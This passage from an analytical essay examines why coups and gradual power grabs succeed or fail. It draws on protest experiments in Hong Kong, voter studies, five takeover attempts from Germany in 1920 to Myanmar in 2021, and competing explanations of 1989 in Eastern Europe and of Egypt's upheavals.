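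Cantoni and colleagues found suggestive evidence for three explanations of why students might be less willing to join a march they expected to be large. If a march needs a certain number of people to influence the government, a student who expects a large crowd may decide he isn't needed. The students also believed that a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. Finally, attending a small march may show more commitment. The students who went after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought tended to have friends with more extreme views.

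In Hong Kong, each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's own chance of marching by about half a percentage point. If people everywhere responded this way, rumours of a huge crowd would reduce turnout and rumours of a small one would raise it. Turnout would tend to settle in between, and there would be no cascades like the one in Granovetter's square.

The result refutes the assumption, made in many models, that people are always more likely to protest when they expect others to join. It does not show that the assumption fails during a takeover. Cantoni and colleagues expect their finding to apply mainly to long-running movements in places that protect some basic rights, where someone who misses one march can attend the next. They think expecting a large turnout may still encourage people to join a single confrontation that will end with either the dictator falling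 or the movement being crushed. A coup is closer to this second case, but nobody has run the same experiment during one.

### Marching with friends

*Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment in the same setting, which changed who marched alongside a student. The experiment tested whether attending one protest makes a person more likely to attend another. People who march twice may care more about the cause, so the researchers needed some students to attend the first march for a reason unrelated to their convictions.

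The researchers offered randomly chosen students HK$350, about US$45, to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march. The task took about five minutes but required being at the march. They made other students a similar offer to measure crowding in metro stations the following weekend, to separate the effect of marching from the effect of the money. They also varied the share of students in each subject and year who received the offer to count marchers: none, 1 per cent, half or three quarters.

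The analysis covered 849 students. The payment raised march attendance in 2017 regardless of how many of a student's classmates had received the same offer. A year later, without payment, attendance was still higher among the students who had been paid, but only where at least half of their group had also received the offer.

Friendship is the most likely explanation for the effect. Students in the groups with many offers made more new friends who were politically active, and were the most likely to follow through on plans to go. Bursztyn and colleagues found no compelling evidence that changes in political opinions explained the effect, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule this out. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that organisers who want long-term commitment should build a movement through social groups.

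The 2016 experiment concerned turnout among students in general, while this one concerned friends, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A student who hears how many students overall plan to march can judge whether he is needed. A friend's attendance makes the day more enjoyable, simplifies the arrangements and makes it embarrassing to stay away. Threshold models may therefore describe circles of friends better than a city of strangers. A movement facing a gradual power grab may need to keep people involved for years, and getting them to come in groups may do more than advertising the size of the last crowd.

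### Voters who forgive

Many people who would never face a line of soldiers can still stop a gradual power grab by voting against the leader. To test whether his own supporters would do so, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked 1,691 Americans to choose repeatedly between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' party, policies and personal background varied at random. Some also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, ignoring the rulings of judges appointed by the other party, or prosecuting journalists who would not reveal their sources.

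Because the features varied at random, Graham and Svolik could measure how many votes candidates lost by taking an undemocratic position and compare this with the effect of party or policy. On average they lost about 11.7 per cent of the vote. But many of the invented contests were unrealistic. In some, for instance, both candidates belonged to the same party, which made it easy to punish one of them. In contests that resembled real elections, the penalty fell to about 3.5 per cent. (This figure is unrelated to the 3.5% rule.) Strong partisans and people with extreme policy views were the least likely to abandon their candidate, and the penalty was smaller when the candidates' policies were further apart.

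Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, a 2017 special election in Montana. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare votes cast before and after the assault. They again concluded that few voters had punished the candidate, and Gianforte won the seat.

A penalty of a few points can still decide a close race. Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall found that Republicans who denied the result of the 2020 presidential election did about two or three percentage points worse in the statewide races of 2022 than other Republicans, which is similar to Graham and Svolik's estimate. But a penalty of that size would not protect a democracy from a popular leader with a comfortable majority. Donald Trump won the presidency again in 2024 despite his efforts to overturn the 2020 election.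 People had many other reasons for their votes, which is Graham and Svolik's point.

Later studies mostly confirm that voters tolerate violations by their own side, but disagree about why. Voters may recognise a violation but decide that other things matter more. Suthan Krishnarajan argued instead, in *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), that people tend to see an act as democratic when they like the politician's policies. Natasha Wunsch, Marc Jacob and Laurenz Derksen reported in *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* (2025) that, in a similar experiment in Poland, voters' ideas of democracy affected whether they punished a candidate for violating it. If so, voters tolerate violations partly because of the coordination problem that Weingast described.

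*Who Will Defend Democracy?* (John Carey and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in the United States. Voters of both parties penalised candidates who broke several democratic norms, but they divided along party lines over voter identification laws, which one side sees as protecting elections and the other as restricting them. Gabor Simonovits, Jennifer McCoy and Levente Littvay (2022) found that Americans were more willing to support weakening democratic checks when their own party was in power.

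Derek Holliday and colleagues were more optimistic in *Uncommon and Nonpartisan* (2024), finding that few Americans of either party say they support breaking democratic norms when asked directly. The two findings are compatible, since someone can disapprove of closing polling stations and still vote for the candidate who proposes it. But they suggest different remedies. Voters who wanted authoritarian rule would have to be persuaded otherwise, while voters who dislike violations but tolerate them might respond to a rival candidate from their own side of politics.

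Polarisation, which Graham and Svolik considered the main obstacle, may need a narrower definition. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood (2023) changed how much Americans disliked the other party and found little effect on their support for democratic norms. Personal hostility may therefore matter less than the policies at stake, since voters who quite like their opponents may still refuse to accept an election loss that would change policy on abortion or taxes.

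### Answers given in safety

None of the soldiers in Grewal's survey had to decide whether to shoot, because the army never ordered its troops to fire on the Hirak. Nobody can therefore check the prediction that they would have refused. The soldiers' answers could be wrong in either direction, since one who said the army would refuse might obey when his commander threatened him with a court martial, and one who expected obedience might find that he could not fire when he saw his neighbours in the crowd.

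Differences between groups in an experiment are more trustworthy than the overall percentages, because a tendency to give respectable answers should affect all groups alike. But reading a one-sentence reminder on a phone screen is very different from standing for six hours in front of people who are chanting, offering water or throwing stones. The experiment can show the direction in which an appeal to brotherhood shifts conscripts' answers, but not how much it would change their behaviour in the street.

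The Hong Kong studies come closer to measuring real conduct, because the students had to decide whether to march. Attendance was self-reported, so in 2016 the researchers tested whether students answered sensitive questions honestly. They compared direct answers with answers from a covert method, in which students report only how many statements on a list they agree with, which hides their view of any single one. Students reported as much support for independence from China when asked directly as they did under the covert method. But 22 per cent said directly that they supported using violence to win political rights, and the covert method put the figure about 17 points higher. Many students concealed this opinion, the one most likely to get them into trouble, even at a university where opposition was legal and common.

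The marches were lawful and mostly peaceful. The experiments took place before a national security law passed in Beijing took effect in Hong Kong in 2020, so they cannot show how the same students would behave under it. The voters in Graham and Svolik's experiment faced no danger, and they learned of each violation from a neutral description. In a real campaign, the candidate would deny it, friendly broadcasters would defend it, and many voters would never hear of it. On the other hand, voters can overlook a line about polling stations in a list of policies much more easily than soldiers outside parliament.

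A ruler can also choose which troops to send. When protests broke out in the South Korean city of Kwangju in May 1980, Chun Doo-hwan sent troops from Kyongsang, his home region, and hundreds of people died. Most South Korean soldiers might have said in a survey that they were unwilling to fire, but Chun needed only the units that were willing.

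## Five attempted takeovers compared

Past takeover attempts are a better guide than surveys to what soldiers do when a crowd blocks their way and whether a strike starts soon enough to matter, because surveys cannot show either. Attempts in South Korea, Germany, the Soviet Union, Turkey and Myanmar make a useful comparison because large numbers of people resisted all five, but the armed forces responded very differently. The cases also differ in how quickly the public found out, what cooperation people could withhold, who else resisted and what happened afterwards.

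### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon declared martial law on live television late on 3 December 2024, so the public knew almost immediately. Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law* puts the declaration at 10:23 pm and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Rallies take place across Seoul on second anniversary of Dec. 3* at 10:27, probably because the speech lasted several minutes. Regan, Seo and Bae, in *South Korea punishes former president who thought he could unravel democracy*, interviewed Song Hwa, who runs an online clothing business. She saw the news in her group chats at about 10:40, took a screenshot of the part of the constitution that lets the National Assembly end martial law, and drove to the Assembly with her husband. They avoided the main roads because they expected soldiers to have closed them, and they met no obstacles. When they parked at about 11:30, hundreds of people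 were already at the front gate.

Under the article Song had saved, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. Won's *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* describes this power as a safeguard in the 1987 Constitution, adopted as military rule was ending. The Assembly has 300 members, so Yoon's opponents had to get at least 151 lawmakers into the chamber to vote, and the plotters had to keep them out. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey there and, as GIGA (2025) recounts, called on citizens to defend the building. Viewers learned where to go and knew that many others had received the same call.

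The plotters came close to succeeding. Police sealed the gates, forcing many lawmakers to climb the walls, and some never got in. According to Inquirer's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, the Speaker, Woo Won-shik, arrived at 11:14 pm, and more than 150 lawmakers were there by around midnight, about when military helicopters landed in the grounds. Soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building at 12:24 am, The Korea Times (2024) reported, while aides and officials blocked the corridors with furniture. Woo opened the session at 12:47, and at 1:02 all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's own party, according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*. The motion would have passed without those 18, but their votes made it harder for Yoon to dismiss the result as an opposition manoeuvre.

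Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that the Assembly could not have passed the resolution if the helicopters had arrived forty minutes earlier. The timing supports this, since at about 11:20 the Speaker had only just arrived and there was probably no majority in the building. A colonel who helped control the airspace over central Seoul later testified that he had withheld clearance for the flight because nobody would explain its purpose. The crowd was still gathering when he withheld it, so it can hardly have influenced him.

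Once the troops had landed, civilians delayed them further. ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* describes a small group that surrounded an armoured vehicle and shouted at the soldiers inside until many police arrived and cleared a path. Inside the building, staff had to stop the soldiers who got past the crowd. In The Korea Times' *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops*, Park You-soo recalls grabbing two soldiers and hanging on until they all fell to the floor. He compares the citizens outside to a breakwater, because they held back enough soldiers for the staff to cope with the rest.

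Troops also went to the National Election Commission that night, met no such crowd, and took control of its buildings. The Constitutional Court's ruling of April 2025 (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025) found that the troops restricted access, confiscated the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems. The contrast is weak evidence that the crowd at the Assembly made a difference, because a few night staff are much easier to overpower than a parliament full of lawmakers and aides, and the plotters had less need to hurry at the commission, which had no power to end the decree.

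The soldiers at the Assembly could have used much more force. According to the Constitutional Court, Yoon ordered commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough lawmakers had gathered to vote. Park thought the men he grappled with were highly trained and clearly holding back. An opposition aide quoted in The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders* thought soldiers were turning a blind eye as lawmakers entered. I-CONnect's *The professional duty to resist unlawful orders* praises officers who resisted their instructions, including Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command, who testified that he had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.

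Many others obeyed. GIGA found that significant parts of the deployed units complied, and Asia News Network's commentary accuses the generals of trying to carry out most of Yoon's orders. The police also cooperated, and the Constitutional Court later dismissed their national chief for trying to stop lawmakers from reaching the chamber, according to Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025).

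Some of the soldiers' restraint may have been part of the plan. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* notes that the judges who sentenced Yoon gave him some credit for efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force. A soldier who pushed people aside without hitting them may therefore have been following his orders rather than resisting them.

The vote gave the troops a lawful reason to leave, but Park remembers them politely explaining that nobody had confirmed the resolution to them and they had to wait for orders. They soon flew out, but Yoon did not lift the decree until a Cabinet meeting at 4:30 am. If the constitution had not obliged him to comply, the vote would still have shown commanders that much of the political class opposed him. But each commander would have had to decide whether that was reason enough to disobey a president.

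The Constitutional Court found that the Assembly could act so quickly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. Yoon had argued, as Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, that martial law was too brief to have done any harm. The judges could reject that argument without working out how much each group had contributed, but the order of events suggests that both mattered. Lawmakers were able to gather because the helicopters arrived late, and the people blocking the troops then delayed them long enough for a vote. Even so, a "less amateurish" attempt might have succeeded, according to GIGA.

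The public had more time to influence what happened to Yoon afterwards. Impeachment required 200 votes, eight more than the opposition parties had, and a first motion failed when most of Yoon's party stayed away. Demonstrators then filled the streets in freezing weather. On 14 December the Assembly impeached him with the help of at least a dozen lawmakers from his party, according to Michigan Public (2025). The protests put pressure on those lawmakers, but so did the news that the plotters had meant to arrest politicians, including their own party's leader.

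Yoon's supporters also protested in the streets. His guards kept investigators out of his residence until 15 January, and four days later a mob stormed the court that had just ordered his continued detention. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025, and Lee won the election that followed.

On 19 February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It ruled that a president can commit this crime even by using a constitutional power, if he aims to stop parliament from functioning for a substantial period. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that prosecutors are again seeking the death penalty in his appeal, and that the verdict is due on 26 January 2027. In December 2026, another court reduced a separate sentence from 30 years to 23. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court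 cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that Yoon received that sentence for sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law.

The Supreme Court has not yet considered the life sentence, but it has ruled on two related cases. On 9 July 2026 it upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for denying Cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the martial-law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. Kim (2026) reported in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that this ruling is final. On 19 November the court declared the decree unconstitutional and illegal, according to News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026). But it sent the case of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, back to a lower court because, according to Korea JoongAng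 Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*, prosecutors had not proved that Han intended to subvert the constitution before the declaration.

These punishments could make officers more reluctant to join a future attempt, but only if they last. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who seized power in South Korea in 1979–80, was also convicted but later pardoned.

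### Germany, March 1920

Germans had days to respond to the Kapp Putsch and powerful organisations ready to act. On Saturday 13 March 1920, a brigade that the government had ordered to disband marched into Berlin. Its backers, General Walther von Lüttwitz and the right-wing official Wolfgang Kapp, declared Kapp chancellor. The defence minister wanted the army to stop them, but most senior generals would not let German soldiers fire on one another. According to *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (Zunes, 2017), a comparative study of popular resistance to military takeovers, nearly all the military either supported the putsch or stayed neutral.

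The government fled and called for a general strike, which the trade unions backed the same day. Zunes reports that up to 12 million people stopped work and that Berlin's gas, water and electricity failed. The unions already had millions of members and experienced local officials, so the strikers did not first have to find one another, as people organising through a group chat might.

The strike hurt everyone in Berlin, including the strikers' own families, and a ruler who did not care about their suffering might have tried to wait it out. But civil servants and bankers also kept the plotters from governing, even though they occupied the government's offices. The banks refused Kapp money, many officials would not take his instructions, and Zunes writes that the plotters couldn't even find secretaries to type their memos. Kapp gave up on 17 March, after four days, as he was also losing support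 among Berlin's officers and police.

The army never defended the elected government, so the case shows that a coup can fail even when no significant force fights it. However, Kapp was an easy opponent. He had prepared little and, with no administrators of his own, needed the civil service immediately.

The restored republic gained little security from its victory. In the Ruhr, workers who had armed themselves against the putsch kept fighting for more radical changes, and the government sent in the army, including units that had just supported Kapp. More than a thousand people died. The governing coalition lost its majority in the June election, and the courts punished almost none of the plotters.

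Twelve years later, the unions faced a similar decision under worse conditions. In July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree to depose the Social Democratic government of Prussia, Germany's largest state. Union and party leaders decided against a general strike. More than five million Germans were out of work, so employers could have replaced strikers easily, and the lawful president had signed Papen's decree. People's experience of resisting in 1920 was therefore not enough to ensure that they would resist again.

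### Soviet Union, August 1991

The men who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev seemed to control everything they needed. They included his vice-president, his prime minister, and the heads of the army, the interior ministry and the KGB security service. On 18 August 1991 they confined him to his holiday home in Crimea. Early the next morning, state radio and television announced that he was ill and that an emergency committee had taken over. Tanks entered Moscow the same morning.

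They failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, two months earlier. He reached the Russian parliament building, known as the White House, climbed onto a tank outside it and denounced the coup as illegal. That evening the state news programme unexpectedly showed pictures of him there. Viewers across the country, and commanders who were deciding whom to obey, learned that the committee had an opponent who was still free and had a claim to lawful authority.

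Yeltsin called for a general strike, but few workplaces outside some mining regions joined it. Most Soviet citizens waited to see who would win. The resistance that mattered was in a few cities. Tens of thousands of people surrounded the White House in Moscow with barricades, and in Leningrad the mayor persuaded the regional commander to keep troops out of the city while huge crowds gathered. Noncooperation on the German scale was therefore unnecessary in 1991, at least against plotters this unsure of themselves.

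To finish the coup, the committee had to storm the White House. By the night of 20 August, an assault would have meant killing large numbers of civilians in front of foreign cameras. Officers in the KGB's Alpha unit, which was due to lead the assault, would not attack, and several senior army and air force commanders also held back. Three young men died that night when crowds confronted a column of armoured vehicles in a nearby underpass. The next day, the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow.

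It is hard to know how firmly the officers refused. After a coup fails, everyone involved has reason to claim he opposed it from the start, and some of those who said so in 1991 had spent two days preparing the assault on the White House. Testimony from South Korean officers should be treated with the same caution, since many of them faced prosecution. But the assault on the White House never happened, even though the committee had the means to order it, so someone in the chain of command must have hesitated.

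Gorbachev returned, but he had lost most of his power to Yeltsin, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December. In September 1993 Yeltsin illegally dissolved the Russian parliament. When armed supporters of the parliament fought back in October, he ordered tanks to shell the White House, and this time the army obeyed, after some hesitation. Well over a hundred people died. A new constitution then gave the president much greater powers.

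### Turkey, July 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, soldiers closed Istanbul's bridges over the Bosphorus, and jets flew low over Ankara. Shortly after midnight, a presenter on state television read a statement saying that the armed forces had taken power. The plotters had taken the main state channel but not the private ones. Within half an hour, President Erdoğan appeared on one of them by video call on a presenter's phone and asked people to go to the squares and airports. Mosques repeated his appeal over their loudspeakers.

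Thousands of people confronted soldiers and climbed onto tanks. The soldiers fired on several crowds, and aircraft bombed the parliament. About 250 people died opposing the coup, far more than in Seoul or Moscow. Those who stayed on the streets accepted much greater danger than the students in the Hong Kong experiments did.

The plotters were a minority within the armed forces, though they held the chief of the general staff hostage. The commander of the army based in Istanbul publicly opposed them within hours, and police special forces fought them. All the main opposition parties condemned the coup, including some that Erdoğan had treated as enemies. By the following afternoon, the government was back in control.

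The crowds blocked roads, slowed troop movements and made it obvious that the plotters had not won. But loyal forces might have defeated such a small faction without the crowds' help. The plotters had also started several hours early because they feared discovery, and so lost the chance to act while most people were asleep. The public's contribution is harder to separate from the army's here than in Germany, where no loyal army intervened.

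Erdoğan's government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric who lived in the United States and denied involvement. Five days after the attempt, it declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. It used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees, and arrested tens of thousands of people, including journalists and Kurdish politicians who had no evident connection to the coup. In April 2017, during the state of emergency, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that abolished the post of prime minister and let the president govern partly by decree.

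Weingast's coordination problem helps explain why people who had united against the coup did not unite against purges that targeted one group after another. Anyone who defended a dismissed judge also risked looking like a supporter of the plotters. Mass mobilisation tends to strengthen whoever it defends, and in Turkey that was a president who was already gradually seizing power. Zunes cites Turkey as a case where a civilian government used successful popular resistance to consolidate authoritarian rule.

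### Myanmar from February 2021

Myanmar's army launched its coup before dawn on 1 February 2021, hours before a newly elected parliament was due to meet. It arrested the president, many other politicians and Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party had won the election by a landslide. The generals claimed the election was fraudulent and promised a new one after a year-long state of emergency. The public knew about the coup that morning despite cuts to communications, but the leaders most able to coordinate a response were already in custody.

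People organised quickly anyway. The following evening, residents of Yangon banged pots and pans from their windows, which let them show how many opposed the coup without going outside. Doctors and nurses began to stop work on 3 February. Teachers, railway workers, bank staff and civil servants joined them in what became the Civil Disobedience Movement. Banks closed for weeks, trains stopped, and on 22 February a general strike brought huge crowds into towns across the country. The economy shrank by nearly a fifth that year.

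The Burmese strike was closer in scale and variety to the German strike than anything in Seoul or Moscow, but it failed to win over the army. This was partly because soldiers' families commonly lived in military compounds with their own schools and hospitals, so fewer soldiers had neighbours among the strikers. The army also owned large businesses, and the state received foreign currency from gas exports, which bank clerks could not easily interrupt. The generals could therefore tolerate damage to the ordinary economy that would have ruined Kapp. The army had also fought ethnic minorities for decades, and many of its units were accustomed to attacking civilians.

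Myanmar's troops began shooting protesters in February 2021, and on a single day in late March they killed more than a hundred people. Several thousand soldiers and police deserted over the following months, mostly as individuals, and no major unit changed sides. Individual desertions reduce a force one person at a time, whereas a battalion that refuses an order may also persuade others to refuse.

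Ousted lawmakers formed a rival government in April, and many young protesters went to the border regions for military training. This armed resistance cannot explain the initial crackdown, because the army was killing unarmed people before it began. It may have made later defections less likely, since soldiers had more reason to fear an opponent who was shooting at them. But by then there was little sign that further peaceful protest would have won them over.

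In late 2023 and 2024, ethnic armies and newer resistance forces captured large areas from the army, including a regional military headquarters, and the generals introduced conscription to replace their losses. The army later recovered some territory, partly because China pressed armed groups near its border to stop fighting. The generals held the promised elections in stages between December 2025 and January 2026. Suu Kyi's party could not stand because the authorities had dissolved it, and the army's party won. More than five years after the coup, the fighting continues and has killed many people. The resistance has prevented the generals from governing much of the country but has not removed them from power.

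### What five cases can prove

| | How fast people knew | What people withheld or blocked | What the armed forces did | Who else resisted | What came after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | Within minutes | Access to parliament | Some stalled or held back, others complied | Lawmakers, parliamentary staff | President removed and jailed, democracy intact |
| Germany, 1920 | Same day | Work, money, administration | Mostly neutral or supportive of the coup | Elected government, unions, officials, banks | Republic restored but weakened |
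| Soviet Union, 1991 | Next morning | Access to the Russian parliament | Commanders would not storm it | Yeltsin, some city leaders | State dissolved, and Yeltsin later used force against parliament |
| Turkey, 2016 | Within hours | Roads, bridges, airports | Most did not join, and some fought the plotters | President, police, all main parties | President concentrated power |
| Myanmar, 2021 | Same morning | Work, banking, transport | Stayed united and fired on crowds | Ousted lawmakers, ethnic armies | Civil war, generals still in power |

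Even a few chosen cases can disprove a general rule, since that takes only one counterexample. Myanmar shows that even a vast strike may not defeat a united army. The Soviet case shows that a coup can fail without a general strike, and the German case shows that a coup can fail without loyal troops to fight it. Turkey shows that the public can help defeat a takeover and still end up with a more authoritarian government.

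The cases are much less useful for explaining why takeovers fail. The clearest difference between Myanmar and the other four is that Myanmar's army stayed united behind the coup. But in the other four, someone with lawful authority also remained free to tell the public that the takeover was illegal and what to do about it. In Myanmar, the army had arrested most such people by early morning. Both explanations fit all five cases equally well, so a sixth case in which the leaders escaped arrest but the army stayed united would be more informative than another case like Seoul.

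The cases also cannot show how often resistance succeeds, because four of the five takeovers collapsed within days, a far higher failure rate than the datasets record for either coups or self-coups.

Zunes's study can help check whether these five cases are representative, because its twelve detailed cases include only one of them, the Soviet coup. Resistance failed in two of the twelve, Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012. In two others, Sudan and Egypt, officers removed a ruler during a popular uprising, and an antidemocratic coup came later. Myanmar is therefore less unusual than it seems when compared only with four failed takeovers. The study also includes Burkina Faso, a much poorer country than South Korea, where a popular uprising reversed a coup within days in 2015.

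Zunes concludes from twelve cases that resisters should defend society as a whole rather than concentrate on a particular place, because holding government buildings is not the same as holding power. That fits Berlin, where Kapp held the buildings but could not use them. It fits Seoul poorly, because the law required lawmakers to assemble and vote, so the outcome depended on one chamber. Zunes studied attempts by soldiers and other security forces to overthrow constitutional governments, which excludes self-coups like Yoon's. The advice may therefore need changing when the legal remedy depends on a meeting.

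The study's publisher, the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, promotes civil resistance, but the study still includes clear defeats. A more serious problem is that Zunes chose cases in which people resisted, as they did in all five cases here, so neither set includes a coup that succeeded because nobody resisted.

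## How historians and political scientists explain the outcomes

Scholars who agree on what happened in a confrontation often disagree about why it ended that way. Some 70,000 people marched in the East German city of Leipzig on 9 October 1989, up from 20,000 the week before, according to the Dublin Review of Books' *Out of the Ice* (2009). The authorities had assembled 8,000 police, soldiers and secret policemen and told hospitals to prepare beds, as the historian Timothy Garton Ash recounts in The New York Review of Books. Nobody opened fire, and nine days later the country's leader, Erich Honecker, was out of office.

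At least four explanations fit that evening. The crowd may simply have been too large to disperse. The elite was splitting, since three local party officials had joined a public appeal for calm and some of Honecker's colleagues were preparing to remove him. The men in command on the spot held back while they waited for instructions from Berlin. And the state was already weak, with heavy debts and no promise of Soviet help. Each explanation relies on different evidence, so different discoveries would count against it:

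| Explanation | What its supporters point to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The people won | Rulers conceded more as protests grew | Concessions that came before the crowds, or similar crowds that failed |
| The elite split | Leaders quarrelled or bargained with opponents | Minutes or diaries showing that leaders stayed united to the end |
| The soldiers decided | Troops stalled or refused orders | No order ever reached them, or the ruler fell although they obeyed |
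| The regime was hollow | Debt, lost belief or lost foreign support before the protests | Equally weak regimes that lasted for years because nobody challenged them |

More than one can be true, since a large crowd may be what divides the elite.

### Eastern Europe in 1989

*A Carnival of Revolution* (Kenney 2002) begins its account of 1989 with small protest movements in central Europe, whereas many accounts begin with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The earliest of these protests were Polish demonstrations after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. On Mardi Gras in 1988, a street-theatre group called Orange Alternative drew several thousand people to a costume party in the Polish city of Wrocław. The police dragged revellers to their vans, and the crowd pulled them out again, freeing one guitarist four times. Kenney argues that activists like these treated arrest as part of the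 game, and that people gradually lost their fear of communism. In terms of the threshold models, practising defiance while the usual penalty was a reprimand may have lowered people's thresholds for more dangerous protests later.

The book draws on underground publications and more than two hundred interviews in twelve countries, according to Princeton University Press. Kenney's best argument is that by January 1987, when Gorbachev began to emphasise openness, the movements had already gone further than he ever would.

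That is good evidence that Gorbachev did not create the movements, but they might still have failed without him. Communist leaders also fell in Bulgaria and Romania, which Kenney does not study and where opposition movements were much weaker. In Bulgaria, the leader's colleagues removed him in November 1989, before the largest demonstrations. Kenney accepts that Gorbachev's pressure partly explains change in the most rigid regimes. In *What Have We Learned since 1989?*, Maier doubts that the carnival was a driving force anywhere and calls it "mood music", but he admits that this judgement probably depends on the historian's own enthusiasms.

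The Polish strikes of 1988 are firmer evidence of pressure from below. In the interview *What is remarkable about the poem and the leaflet together?*, Kenney says that a strike at a single coal mine led the communists and the trade union Solidarity to agree to negotiate. Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, then had to go to the mine and persuade the men to return to work. Kenney first took the strikes as a sign that Solidarity was reviving, but after reading the strikers' poems and leaflets and talking to workers in the town for a week, he concluded that the miners felt isolated and had no real plan. The negotiation they forced went ahead without them, so "the people won" does not describe the miners' experience well.

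Stephen Kotkin's *Uncivil Society* (2009), with a contribution from Jan Gross, attributes the collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe mainly to the communist establishment, which he calls the "uncivil society". In an interview with Princeton University, Kotkin pointed out that dissidents had been just as heroic in 1979 and 1985, and that earlier crowds had not brought communism down. By 1989, he argued, officials had lost confidence because the West was so much richer, and their governments were taking out new foreign loans to repay old ones. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would no longer uphold the governments of eastern Europe, though it had more than 600,000 troops there. When people protested, they set off what Kotkin calls a political bank run. In China, a million people gathered in Tiananmen Square in 1989, but the leadership was willing to crack down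 and the party stayed in power.

These comparisons show that crowds are not enough to bring down a regime. To show that crowds are unnecessary, Kotkin would need examples of equally hollow regimes that fell without them. Bulgaria comes closest, but its leader fell the day after the Berlin Wall opened, when his colleagues could see what protest had done elsewhere. East Germany fits the argument less well, because Honecker was still in charge at the time of the Leipzig march, ten months after the country had lost the Soviet guarantee. Garton Ash adds that Honecker had hidden how much the country owed from most of his colleagues, and that his successor, Egon Krenz, received an honest report only at the end of October. The full scale of the debts therefore cannot explain why the security forces held back on 9 October.

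Garton Ash also rejects the comparison with a bank. States can live with large debts for a long time, and he thinks East Germany could have survived for years if Gorbachev had backed repression. People in a bank run are unorganised and want only their own money back. In Czechoslovakia, by contrast, opponents of the regime set up Civic Forum within days of the first big protests, and the country moved quickly from demonstrations to a general strike. Garton Ash calls 1989 a "refolution", a mixture of reform from above and revolution from below. He stood in the crowds in Warsaw, Budapest, Berlin and Prague, which gave him evidence that a historian working from documents lacks, but perhaps also a reason to want the crowds to have mattered.

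The two accounts partly answer different questions. Kotkin better explains why communist rule collapsed in 1989 rather than 1979, while Garton Ash better explains why it collapsed within weeks, who took over and why so few people died. People deciding whether to resist can do little about when a regime collapses, since they cannot choose who governs the neighbouring superpower, but they have some influence over how it collapses and who takes over.

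Maier suggests that the regimes' weakness and the public's power were linked. Secret-police documents published after the collapse indicate that many leaders knew they had reached a dead end. The shrewder ones understood that they could stay in power by force but could not run a modern economy that way, because martial law does not make people do good work. This is close to the old argument that rulers depend on cooperation, except that the noncooperation was mostly unorganised and took decades to have an effect. Right-wing military regimes were giving up power in the same era, so explanations based only on the failings of communism are incomplete. Maier also credits luck, since a few stones or some panicking young soldiers could have turned the Leipzig march into a massacre.

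Even a small event can support opposite accounts. In Prague, a false report that police had killed a student on 17 November helped bring much larger crowds into the streets. Garton Ash treats the report as an error with large consequences. Ascherson's *They're just not ready* describes the journalist Victor Sebestyen's claim that reformers in the Communist Party planted it, hoping that public anger would remove the hardliners and let the reformers take over. If Sebestyen is right, part of the elite helped bring out the crowds that then forced out the whole party leadership.

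### Egypt's revolution and coup

In Egypt, people have argued even about what to call the events. Mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011. Six days later the army said it would not use force against the protesters, and on 11 February Mubarak resigned and handed power to a council of generals. Many Egyptians called this a revolution, but the constitution gave the generals no right to take over, and some scholars count it as a coup.

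The dispute intensified in 2013. After huge demonstrations on 30 June against Mohamed Morsi, Egypt's elected president, the army gave him 48 hours to settle the crisis, then detained him and suspended the constitution. Supporters of the army's action said it had carried out the people's will. By Powell and Thyne's definition it was a coup regardless of popular support, because soldiers unlawfully removed the head of the government. American law restricts aid to a country whose army has deposed an elected government. The Obama administration avoided triggering this restriction by declining to decide whether a coup had taken place.

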